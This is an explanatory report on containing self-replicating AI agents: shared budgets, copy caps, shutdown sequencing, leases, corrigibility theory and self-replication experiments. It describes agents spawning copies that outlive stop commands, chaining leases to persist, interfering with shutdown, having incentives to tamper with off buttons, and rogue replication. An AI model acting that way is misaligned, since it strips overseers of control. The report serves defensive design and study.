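If the firm lets all the agents draw on one shared balance instead of dividing it, two agents may check the balance at the same moment. If 60 dollars remain and both want to spend 50, both see enough money and the family ends up 40 dollars over budget. Khan reproduced this fault with several agents sharing a budget. The version without safeguards overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions that handled the balance properly never overspent in 30 runs each. One of the three used an ordinary lock, which makes each agent wait until the last one has finished its deduction. This is an old and simple remedy, but developers have to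 remember to use it. Khan's catalogue of 110 reports and requests from open-source agent projects includes 11 in which delegation multiplied the cost. He chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the count shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### Zhu and Wang's rules for replacement, copying and rollback

Dividing a budget among agents is simple while they stay the same, but when they also rewrite themselves, it's less clear who holds the money. If an agent receives 300 dollars and its instructions then change, it's unclear whether it still counts as the agent that received the money, and what should happen if someone restores the old instructions.

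Zhu and Wang answer with a ledger outside the agents' control. It treats each running version as a separate "generation" with a number it never reuses, so the same files launched twice count as two generations. Here is how the firm's budget would move under their rules:

| Event | Spent by the family | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| The manager grants 1,000 dollars | 0 | buyer-0: 1,000 |
| buyer-0 spends 100 | 100 | buyer-0: 900 |
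| A new version replaces buyer-0 | 100 | new buyer-0: 900 |
| It forks into three | 100 | buyer-0, buyer-1, buyer-2: 300 each |
| buyer-2 spends 200 | 300 | 300, 300 and 100 |
| The manager rolls buyer-2 back to its old instructions | 300 | 300, 300 and 100 |

In every row, the money spent plus the money still available comes to 1,000 dollars. The rule allows this total to be less than the original grant but never more.

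When a new version replaces an old one, a single ledger entry removes the old version's authority and gives authority to the new one. If these were two separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to spend.

A fork divides the parent's remaining allowance among its children, and the parent loses its authority. In the packaging log, buyer-0 kept working after it started its copies. Under these rules, it would have to continue as one of the three children, with a new number and its own share of the allowance.

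Rolling an agent back to an earlier version restores its instructions but not the money it has spent. The repaired buyer-2 gets a new approval and only the 100 dollars that its predecessor hadn't spent. If a rollback also restored the budget, an agent could refill it by reverting to an earlier version of itself.

The manager can also revoke an ancestor. Every descendant carries the full list of its ancestors, and the ledger refuses any new request from an agent whose list includes a revoked one. Even if a copy was offline during the revocation, its next request fails. The family can then continue working only if someone outside it issues a new grant when none of its old members is active. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root. A separate ceiling on what active agents may hold at any one time applies throughout, so a new grant can't exceed it.

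No version can approve itself. Approval must come from a party that the proposer doesn't control, and copies of the proposer don't count as independent approvers. For the same reason, income an agent earns shouldn't raise its budget. The firm can pay the money into its own account and decide later whether to issue a new grant.

These rules are stricter than the firm might like. If buyer-1 finishes after spending 40 dollars, the other 260 can't pass to buyer-2 without a new grant, whereas Ye and Tan would return them to a common pool. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, two active agents can't hold the same permission either, so the manager would have to give buyer-1 one set of suppliers and buyer-2 another. (Their general model allows shared permissions if the ledger counts the holders.)

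Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it got all of them right. They compared it with simplified versions of other methods. Requiring new approval after any software change got only 18 right, because it refused every harmless update. A fixed ceiling for each generation got 29 right, but one of its three failures was basic, since it let siblings each have a full copy of the budget. They also killed the program at 16 points during a replacement, and after each restart exactly one version was active.

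Since they wrote the cases, the correct answers and the simplified rivals, a perfect score mostly confirms that the program follows its own specification. The prototype doesn't verify signatures or check who is calling it. The guarantees cover only actions that pass through the checkpoint, a condition that Romanchuk and Bondar's criterion also depends on.

### The race between growth and response

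Hourly doubling was a deliberately pessimistic assumption. If the copies instead double every two hours, with no cap on their number, twelve doublings in a day turn one agent into 2^12 = 4,096.

A population that doubles every two hours grows by a factor of 2^(d/2) during a delay of d hours. If an alarm sounds at 9 p.m., when there are 64 copies, and nobody acts until 9 a.m., there will be 4,096 copies.

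The manager may start shutting down copies and still not stop their growth. At two minutes each, she can shut down 30 copies an hour. A population of N copies that doubles every two hours adds about 0.35N copies an hour (the exact factor is the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). She therefore breaks even at about 87 copies, which the family reaches about thirteen hours after it starts. Beyond that point, she falls further behind. Just holding the population at 4,096 copies would take about 1,420 shutdowns an hour, or nearly fifty people working at her pace.

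So if the manager wants to be able to clear everything by hand in two hours, she should allow no more than 60 copies. She could also cap how fast new ones appear. With at most four new machines an hour, there would be no more than 97 agents after a day. Faster ways of stopping agents allow higher caps, and a lease, which lapses unless someone renews it, can end many permissions at once. A cap on copies is useful even for a well-behaved agent, because some agents in experiments have made more copies than their task needed.

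The two-hour doubling time is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and several things, including money, would slow real growth. At two dollars a machine-hour, the full day of doubling would cost 16,380 dollars, so the firm's 1,000 dollars would run out just before the end of the sixteenth hour, with 128 machines running.

The size of the weights also limits how fast a model can copy itself. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and would take almost four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, so copies that spread this way couldn't double every two hours. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and would take less than two minutes to send. Large models also need specialised hardware that costs far more than two dollars an hour, and cloud providers often give new accounts only a small quota of it.

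Failed copy attempts greatly slow population growth. If a single agent and all its copies each try to make one copy every two hours, and half the attempts fail, the expected population after a day is 1.5^12, or about 130. If every attempt succeeded, it would be 2^12, or 4,096.

Relying on these obstacles to copying would be unwise, because the firm does not set network speeds or chip prices, and both tend to change in ways that make copying easier. Smaller models that can do the same work would also remove much of the delay.

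### What limits cost in useful work

Caps will sometimes make an agent stop halfway through a job, wasting the resources it has already used. Ye and Tan tested limits on a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it, across 70 programming problems. The pair worked either with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, or with no token limit and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 (60.0 per cent) to 37 (52.9 per cent). That drop isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of about that size.

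The variation between runs is more informative than the average. Without limits, the standard deviation was roughly 73,000 tokens, twice the mean, which implies that a few runs consumed a large share of the total. So the best reply to this objection is to set the cap well above what ordinary jobs use and well below what a runaway job would use. The manager can use past jobs to find that range. Some legitimate work will still need more. On a set of logic puzzles, the same researchers got 86 per cent right with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit, compared with 70 per cent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit. The agent should therefore be able to ask for a higher cap, as long as somebody else decides whether to grant it.

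Strict caps can also tie up money. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost, so a firm with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each might set aside 3,000 dollars to spend 500. This hardly matters to a customer who pays after use. A customer who pays in advance can bring the reservation close to the true cost by counting tokens exactly, which adds a second or two to each call.

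### Resources outside the capped accounts

All of these caps apply only to accounts the firm knows about. If a copy rented machines through a free trial elsewhere, those machines wouldn't count toward the manager's quota.

Caps set by others might work, since whoever sells computing power or moves money could check who is buying. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. It would require American providers of rented computing and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers, and would require the providers to report certain transactions involving the training of AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as not enacted. Even if enacted, it wouldn't have caught the packaging firm's stray copy, because the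 firm isn't a foreign customer and a copy that signs up with the manager's details would look like the manager.

Payment checks have a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* reports that two International Monetary Fund experts have warned that these checks rely on a person being there to approve each payment. The experts want payment networks to verify both the agent and the authority its user gave it.

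Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts identity checks in limited areas, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but argues that broad requirements would threaten privacy, speech and innovation. It questions whether regulators could distinguish risky security work from routine work, and recommends trying tougher penalties, better enforcement and better security practice first. This is a fair objection to asking every customer what they are doing, but a weaker one to limiting how quickly any new account can add machines, because that limit requires no new personal information.

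Neither measure is enough, because a copy could spread small purchases over many sellers. The firm's own limits still help because they cap the money and passwords a stray copy can take with it, and a copy that leaves with neither has to earn the money for its first machine or steal access to one.

### Whether a system would restrain itself

A sufficiently clever system might not need such limits. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might decline to create powerful offspring because it couldn't control them, which is the same reason people worry about creating powerful AI.

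Gans, an economist, starts from a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, whose only goal is to make paperclips, takes over all the world's resources to make more of them. He models the world as a "jungle", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The paperclip AI begins with no power to seize anything. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

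Under these assumptions, a power-seeking specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI that created it and would put every resource towards gaining power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, when it could have had some by leaving the specialist off. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave it off. It would switch on a research specialist, because it could still withhold resources from one. The research specialist would face the same choice and also leave the power-seeking specialist off.

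Gans considers two ways an AI might take over without being threatened by the AIs it creates. It might design a specialist that wants only to serve it and then stop. He thinks this would probably fail, because a specialist that is unsure whether its creator will need it again has a reason to keep running and gathering power. The more serious possibility is that an AI could make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals. It would then have no offspring to fear and could still take over. Gans writes that his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this, and that it isn't a call for complacency.

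The argument is even less reassuring for agents that copy themselves. It depends on a conflict of interest between creator and offspring, but a fresh copy of buyer-0 has the same weights, instructions and job, so buyer-0 has no reason to fear it. A conflict could develop later if the copy edited its instructions, and a very far-sighted agent might hold back for that reason. However, Gans's result is about a superintelligence that works out every consequence before it acts, while the firm's agent may start forty copies with little thought about the consequences. The manager also has no way to check whether an agent is restraining itself or just hasn't made copies yet.

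Gans concludes that control over resources is a key to containing harm from AI, and he doesn't offer his argument as a reason to drop limits. He notes that his conclusion may fit with proposals to bar AI systems from owning property. He suggests that such rules might be self-enforcing, because property rights could protect an AI from its own offspring. If he is right, a spending cap would put little burden on the firm, because an agent that restrains itself would rarely reach it.

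## Design reasoning: how a shutdown path works and where it ends

Caps slow a family of agents, but it keeps working until its time or money runs out. At 10:45, when Supplier K rings about the 600-dollar order, buyer-0 and buyer-2 have more than 22 hours left. To end the job now, the manager needs systems at several companies to take the right steps in roughly the right order.

Security teams already have a standard cycle for incidents, which runs from preparation through detection, containment and recovery to a review afterwards. In an abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services writes that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. For an agent that has started copies, the cycle breaks down into smaller steps:

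| Step | At the packaging firm | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | An alarm or a puzzled supplier alerts the manager | The agents carry on until the money or time runs out |
| 2. Decide | Someone with authority chooses what to stop | Staff debate while offers go out |
| 3. Order | One order covers buyer-0 and all its descendants | Different people stop different agents |
| 4. Block new copies | The identity issuer and the cloud account refuse new agents | The list grows while she works through it |
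| 5. Revoke permissions | The gateway, card and cloud account refuse the family's requests | Running copies can still spend and send |
| 6. End processes | The cloud provider stops the machines | Copies keep computing and the bill keeps rising |
| 7. Cancel queued actions | The mail system deletes emails scheduled for later | An offer goes out at six from an agent that ended at eleven |
| 8. Switch to a fallback | A buyer in the office takes over live orders | The factory runs out of boxes |
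| 9. Preserve evidence | The firm keeps each copy's logs, instructions and memory | Nobody can work out why it happened |
| 10. Confirm | Someone who didn't run the shutdown looks for anything still active | The firm is only assuming that the agents stopped |

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes much of this sequence for agents under test. A controller reads the record of what each agent started, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. A separate verifier then checks the result. If the record has gaps, the controller can't separate the family's work from everyone else's, so the shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

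### Detecting trouble and deciding to act

Software can react to some kinds of trouble in under a minute. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes tests in which an agent that used a decoy password lost its access at once. Three attacking agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the decoy went out. The gateway refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept working. In another test, the same alarm cut off a legitimate agent that used the decoy even though it had the correct password.

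A firm can tolerate mistakes like that if the automatic response is only a pause. Suspending buyer-1's permissions for ten minutes delays a few quotes, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it, but shutting buyer-1 down permanently might lose a morning's negotiation.

People take longer to decide, partly because it may be unclear who is allowed to. IT Brew notes that when AI comes built into business software, either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might have the authority to stop it. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. The paper attributes about four-fifths of these gaps to the law and the rest to the technology. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, since a system that somebody stops in time is less likely to cause an incident.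 Still, the packaging firm can easily fix its own part by naming two people who may order a stop without asking anyone and making sure that one of them answers the phone at night.

Lu's design lets several reviewers assess a doubtful action, but its rules must also specify when activity stops without waiting for them to agree, because that activity could affect real systems or people outside the test.

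### Why the order matters

Suppose the manager begins by cancelling D-1 and D-2, the permissions of the two copies. Buyer-0 still holds M-1. When its helpers stop responding, it treats this as a fault and starts buyer-3 with a new permission. That is a reasonable response to a fault, but the manager now has another agent to find. If she had blocked new copies first, her list of agents could not have grown.

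*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that also begins by stopping anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Each outside provider then separately blocks requests that rely on that grant. Requests already in transit may arrive before the block takes effect, so each provider must also account for what it accepted up to that point.

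A shutdown should revoke permissions before it ends processes. Many cloud accounts have a rule that keeps a set number of machines running. If the manager shut down the machines first, the rule would replace them, and the replacements would start work with valid permissions.

The shutdown command should go to the gateway, the identity issuer and the cloud provider before it goes to the agents. An agent that learns of the shutdown while its permissions still work has time to make one last purchase, perhaps with good intentions. In some experiments, models have also interfered with the shutdown itself.

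Stopping an agent can trigger another task. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Somebody has to disable that task before the agent stops.

The fallback and the evidence come late in the table but are sometimes needed earlier. If buyer-1 has taken over the daily reordering of cardboard, its replacement should be working before buyer-1 stops. Lu requires this for any service that must continue. The replacement can't be another copy with the same instructions, because it may repeat the fault. On a national scale, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, cite the US AI Action Plan's aim of minimising how much AI failures affect critical services.

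Ending a rented machine usually wipes its working memory and the evidence in it. Freezing the machine halts the copy and keeps its memory for inspection. If the provider can't freeze it, the firm can revoke the copy's permissions and then save the memory before ending the process. Revocation should come first because saving the memory could take twenty minutes, and an agent that is still placing orders could place more in that time.

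### What counts as stopped

Agent harnesses often have a cancel button, but pressing it may not stop every action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, using simple programs in place of AI models. None of the six guaranteed that an action would stay blocked once an operator had paused, cancelled or timed out a run. Some actions took effect after the operator had seen the run reported as cancelled.

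When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The everyday rate may be lower, since on a more natural set of customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time, which did not trigger the fault. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework. As long as every action had to pass through it, the gate blocked every type of failure he measured and added about a millisecond to each change.

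Even when a cancel button works perfectly, an action can still go through by another route. Suppose buyer-2 puts an acceptance into a supplier's ordering queue at 10:40. By 10:50 the manager's screen shows the task as cancelled, the machine has exited and buyer-2's password no longer works. At 11:00 the supplier's system processes the queue and places the order, because it checked the password twenty minutes earlier. Zhu and Wang make this general point about cancellation receipts, process exits and revoked credentials. Each is evidence about one part of the path, and the order can still go through even when all three are present.

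An action can still happen after every provider has reported that nothing is left. One service can report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another can report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports are true when made. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message that leaves one provider against its receipt at the next.

Zhu and Wang allow the final check to return three answers: the old grant can cause no further effects, it still can, or nobody can tell. A timeout never changes "nobody can tell" to "no further effects". If a supplier's portal gives no way to look up or cancel pending orders, the manager should record the state as unknown and ring the supplier. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action still got through when the program only cancelled the task or only retired the grant, but the version that also put up a barrier refused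 it. All 17 cases came out as specified. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results test their design but are little evidence of how often real providers could support it.

Silence is also weak evidence that a copy has ended, because a copy with a broken connection looks the same from outside. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has each agent send a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, and marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one. But the protocol restores the agent to its former standing if it sends anything later.

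Checking whether a process is running doesn't require understanding what the agents were trying to do. As Lu points out, the verifier doesn't need to be able to solve the process's task either, so fairly simple software can check on a very capable agent.

Some agents should keep running after the shutdown. For example, the firm's logistics department might share a translation agent with buyer-0. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that preserves access to a shared agent while at least one independent line of authority remains valid. The translation agent may keep working for logistics, but it has to discard anything it was about to send for buyer-0.

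### Stop commands and leases

A stop command works only on the copies that receive it. If one of 60 copies is offline, or if its parent ended before passing the command on, that copy keeps running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running, "invisibly and ungoverned", after someone terminates their supervising agent. To be sure that everything stops, the manager needs a complete list of copies and subagents and a working connection to each one.

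A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone with authority renews it, which reverses the default. If the manager does nothing, or loses contact with half the family, the permissions still end.

Suppose leases last ten minutes and no copy's lease may end later than its parent's. If the manager stops all renewals at 10:45, Buyer-0's current lease ends by 10:55. Its children's leases end no later than that, and the same limit applies to every later generation. Every copy therefore loses its permission by 10:55, including copies the manager has no record of.

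If each copy can give its child a fresh ten-minute lease, the line of copies can continue indefinitely, even though no single lease lasts longer than ten minutes. At 10:54, a minute before its own lease ends, buyer-0 starts a child whose lease runs until 11:04. The child does the same at 11:03, and its successor's lease runs until 11:13. Each generation adds nine minutes, so the 88th descendant has a valid lease at midnight.

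Several designs enforce the rule that a child agent must not outlast its parent. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a child's permission may expire sooner than its parent's but never later. Long jobs must renew their permission repeatedly, and the audit log records each renewal. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, any attempt to extend the expiry fails a cryptographic check. Permissions for short-lived subagents typically last minutes, and a chain may include at most three delegations by default. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Deochake and colleagues that ties descendants' authority to their parent's heartbeat, so that the authority expires within a provable time after the heartbeat stops.

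Leases also work well against a growing population, because one that doubles every two hours grows by only about 6 per cent in ten minutes.

With ten-minute leases, 4,096 copies would need about seven renewals a second, which is too many for anyone to approve by hand. Software has to grant them, but if it renews every lease on request, the agents would in effect have permanent permissions. The firm could have the software renew leases only while the manager's own 24-hour grant is in force and the family is within its caps. She would then decide once a day whether to renew her grant, and could withdraw it at any time.

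The right length for a lease depends on what it permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) divides a constant of 60 minutes by a weight for each kind of access, so in its example an agent may have permission to read for 60 minutes and to write for 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the time is up, without needing the agent's cooperation. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) counts uses instead of minutes. An agent that sends one email a second can send 600 during a ten-minute lease, but a lease for ten emails stops it after ten. An idle copy could still keep its permission to send those ten emails for a year, so it makes sense to limit both time and uses, which the second paper's design allows.

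With leases, harmless failures also stop the work. If the renewal server goes down for fifteen minutes, every agent loses its permissions, possibly halfway through a transaction. Longer leases survive more of these faults but give a runaway family more time. A stop command, when it arrives, is also faster than waiting for a lease to expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that cancels every credential derived from the one revoked, including those of subagents. The two methods work well together because the command stops the copies that the manager can reach and the lease expires on the rest.

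### Losing permission and ceasing to run

At 10:55 every copy has lost its permission but may still be running. It can keep computing, read any file already on its machine and visit any website that its network connection allows. If it opened a free account during the morning, that account doesn't depend on the manager's lease. The ten-minute lease ends access only to services that check it, using their own clocks.

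The firm can close much of this gap by putting the machines themselves under the lease. When the lease on a rented machine ends, the cloud provider switches the machine off, and the copy running on it stops. This covers only the machines in the firm's account.

A copy's password can also remain valid after the copy ends, and another program that finds the password can use it. A stopped machine's disk may hold the weights, the harness and a saved instruction to start again on Monday. Lu would therefore require someone to check the configuration and review all saved state before anyone restarts the work.

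### Reasons a system might have to avoid a stop

All of these steps act on an agent's surroundings, and none depends on its consent. An old argument for this design is that an agent with almost any goal will usually do worse at it if someone switches it off. Buyer-0, for example, can't collect three quotes if it isn't running. An agent may therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

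Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a technical problem. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have incentives to resist it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves.

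Soares and colleagues examined utility functions, which score outcomes for an agent to maximise. They wanted one that makes the agent shut down when someone presses a button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and passes the shutdown behaviour on to any subsystem it creates, including copies of itself. They could not show that any proposal met all these requirements.

Suppose buyer-0 scores a finished job at 100 and a shutdown at 0. Its designers add 100 points to the shutdown score so that the agent gains nothing by guarding its shutdown button or by pressing it. The agent then also has no reason to repair the button when it breaks, or to give its copies one. Buyer-0 could also obey a shutdown command promptly and leave buyer-2 running. *Human Control* (2023) includes subagents in its formal model of shutdown and distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the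 system actually shuts down.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied the narrower question of what an agent learns from interruptions. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards by trial and error. If people keep stopping a robot whenever it goes outdoors, it may learn that it gets less reward outdoors, or that it gets more by avoiding the people. They define an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though the interruptions would never happen. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property, and that another, Sarsa, has it after a small change. The result assumes that the agent resumes after each interruption and keeps exploring. It doesn't cover an agent that understands in advance that someone is about to switch it off permanently.

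Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason to accept a stop. Their game has one human and one robot. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, the robot wants what is best for the human, and it doesn't know U. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

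Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead.

Say buyer-2 is considering a one-year contract, and believes there is a 60 per cent chance that it is worth 100 to the firm and a 40 per cent chance that it costs the firm 80. Signing at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the manager always judges correctly, she approves the good contract and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The gain is 32. The table adds a manager who sometimes errs, equally often in both directions, and an agent that is nearly certain:

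| Chance that the contract is good | Manager is right | Sign at once | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always | 28 | 60 | 32 |
| 60% | 80% of the time | 28 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 60% | 60% of the time | 28 | 23.2 | −4.8 |
| 99% | Always | 98.2 | 99 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 99% of the time | 98.2 | 98.0 | −0.2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is guaranteed to be the best choice only when the human is perfectly rational. In the last row of the table, a manager who is wrong once in a hundred decisions is not reliable enough for a very confident agent to defer to. Not deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving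 car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler.

Designers can't fix this just by making the robot more uncertain, because a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off. The game also assumes that the agent's real aim is the human's good, which many people doubt. It has only one robot, so it doesn't show whether a copy with edited instructions would share the original's uncertainty.

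In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. In Thorstad's account of the first theorem, the agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

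Suppose buyer-0 values carrying on at 100 and being stopped at 20. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 30 per cent chance of a press, so it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If it can cut that chance to 10 per cent, it expects 92, so it tampers with the button. Thornley's proof makes weaker assumptions than this example. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers better chances of better outcomes, and that it doesn't mind swapping chances between outcomes it ranks equally. It also assumes that the agent plans by working backwards from its own later choices, and cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. In an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up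 more to manipulate the button.

Thorstad doesn't challenge the other assumptions, but notes that some natural replies to Thornley reject the last one, about tampering. He starts from the difference between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its job but prefer to stop once someone asks. He argues that the older argument from self-preservation also has a gap, because an agent may have several goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. He mainly questions the further claim that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down, which he thinks needs much more support. He also warns that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance.

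Thornley's theorem shows which assumptions a designer must break, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't show that actual systems will resist shutdown. Nobody knows how closely a language model in a harness fits those assumptions. Some work, including *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. For the packaging firm, a cooperative agent makes a shutdown quicker and cleaner, but the gateway and the leases should work just as well against an uncooperative one.

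### Copies that no order reaches

A shutdown path ends at the last machine, account or gateway that the operator controls. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer cannot shut down the stolen copy, because it has no connection to the developer's servers. The same is true of other people's copies of an open-weight model from the day of its release, although the people running them have usually done nothing wrong.

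Leases help a little even here. A stray copy of buyer-1 loses access to the firm's card, suppliers and cloud account within ten minutes, and then has to find its own money and hardware. But a lease can't stop the weights themselves from running, because whoever runs them controls the software that would check it.

In 2024 METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control obtain money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. Kinniment and colleagues had this situation in mind when they left escape off their list of abilities. How the first copy escaped matters little if the population can then support itself, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

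*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, makes a preliminary assessment of three responses to a globally distributed AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, usually produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which damages electronics over a wide area. The second is a global shutdown of the internet, and the third is a specialised "tool AI" that would fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and that each involved great uncertainty and catastrophic collateral damage.

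An electromagnetic pulse would also wreck equipment that hospitals and the defenders themselves need. An internet shutdown would leave copies running on machines with their own power, and people would lose their main means of coordinating a response. An AI that hunts other AIs across the world's networks would need its own provenance record, resource limits and tested shutdown.

Governments might also be slow to learn what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

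Defences that don't rely on a universal switch offer more hope. Jason Rebholz, of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that such a switch is close to impossible today. He advises firms to control their own agents and keep other people's out, and says that existing cyber defences still work, though attacks will come faster. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure, even from a superintelligence. If hardening succeeded, it would also protect against deliberate misuse of AI and against open-weight models, though the post's author expects it to be difficult.

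Arithmetic gives this case some support, because defenders don't have to reach every copy at once. Suppose each copy tries to make one more every two hours and half of the attempts succeed, so the number of copies grows by half. If defenders then remove a third of all copies in each two-hour period, the number stays level, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If there are 64 copies at the start, removing 40 per cent each period leaves about 18 after a day, while removing 25 per cent leaves about 263. Anything that makes copying fail more often, such as a cloud provider's small quota for new accounts, also lowers the share that defenders have to remove.

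Removing a copy is ordinary work. Every copy runs on hardware whose owner can switch it off, even if the developer can't. Cloud providers can close accounts, banks can freeze payments, and the firms a copy contacts can block it. None of them needs to know the copy's full lineage to do this.

The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. In practice, defenders would find the conspicuous ones first and the rest more slowly, so keeping the number of copies low is a more realistic aim than removing every one. Even removing every running copy of an open-weight model might not last, because anyone could download the weights and start again.

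## Experiments on acquiring resources and self-replication

How often copying attempts succeed partly determines whether stray copies could spread faster than people remove them. Researchers have measured this success rate since 2023, mostly by giving a model direct access to another machine or a target that was easy to break into. The results are therefore good evidence of a model's skill at copying itself, but weaker evidence of whether it would do so unasked, and weaker still of whether it could get onto defended machines.

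### Early tests and claims

Kinniment and colleagues tested their four agents on 12 tasks in 2023. The agents completed only the easiest ones and made some progress on the others. The team warned that such tests could not rule out that agents in the near future could replicate.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that existing models could replicate themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, in ten trials Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy of itself 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so 90 per cent. In a 2025 paper, they claimed self-replication "with No Human Intervention". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model of 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 per cent of the time in that work.

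"No human intervention" is true only of the run itself. People had built the harness, given the model access to the target and told it to copy itself. As BGR notes, the models couldn't have copied themselves without the tools in the harness. Once started, they solved some problems themselves, for example by ending programs that got in the way or rebooting the system. This shows real skill at system administration, but the trials don't show whether a model could get onto a machine that nobody had given it access to.

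### Testing replication in parts

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a more systematic set of tests called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, getting a copy to run on other hardware, and keeping it there for a long time. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them.

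The five models could start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run on new customers, and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

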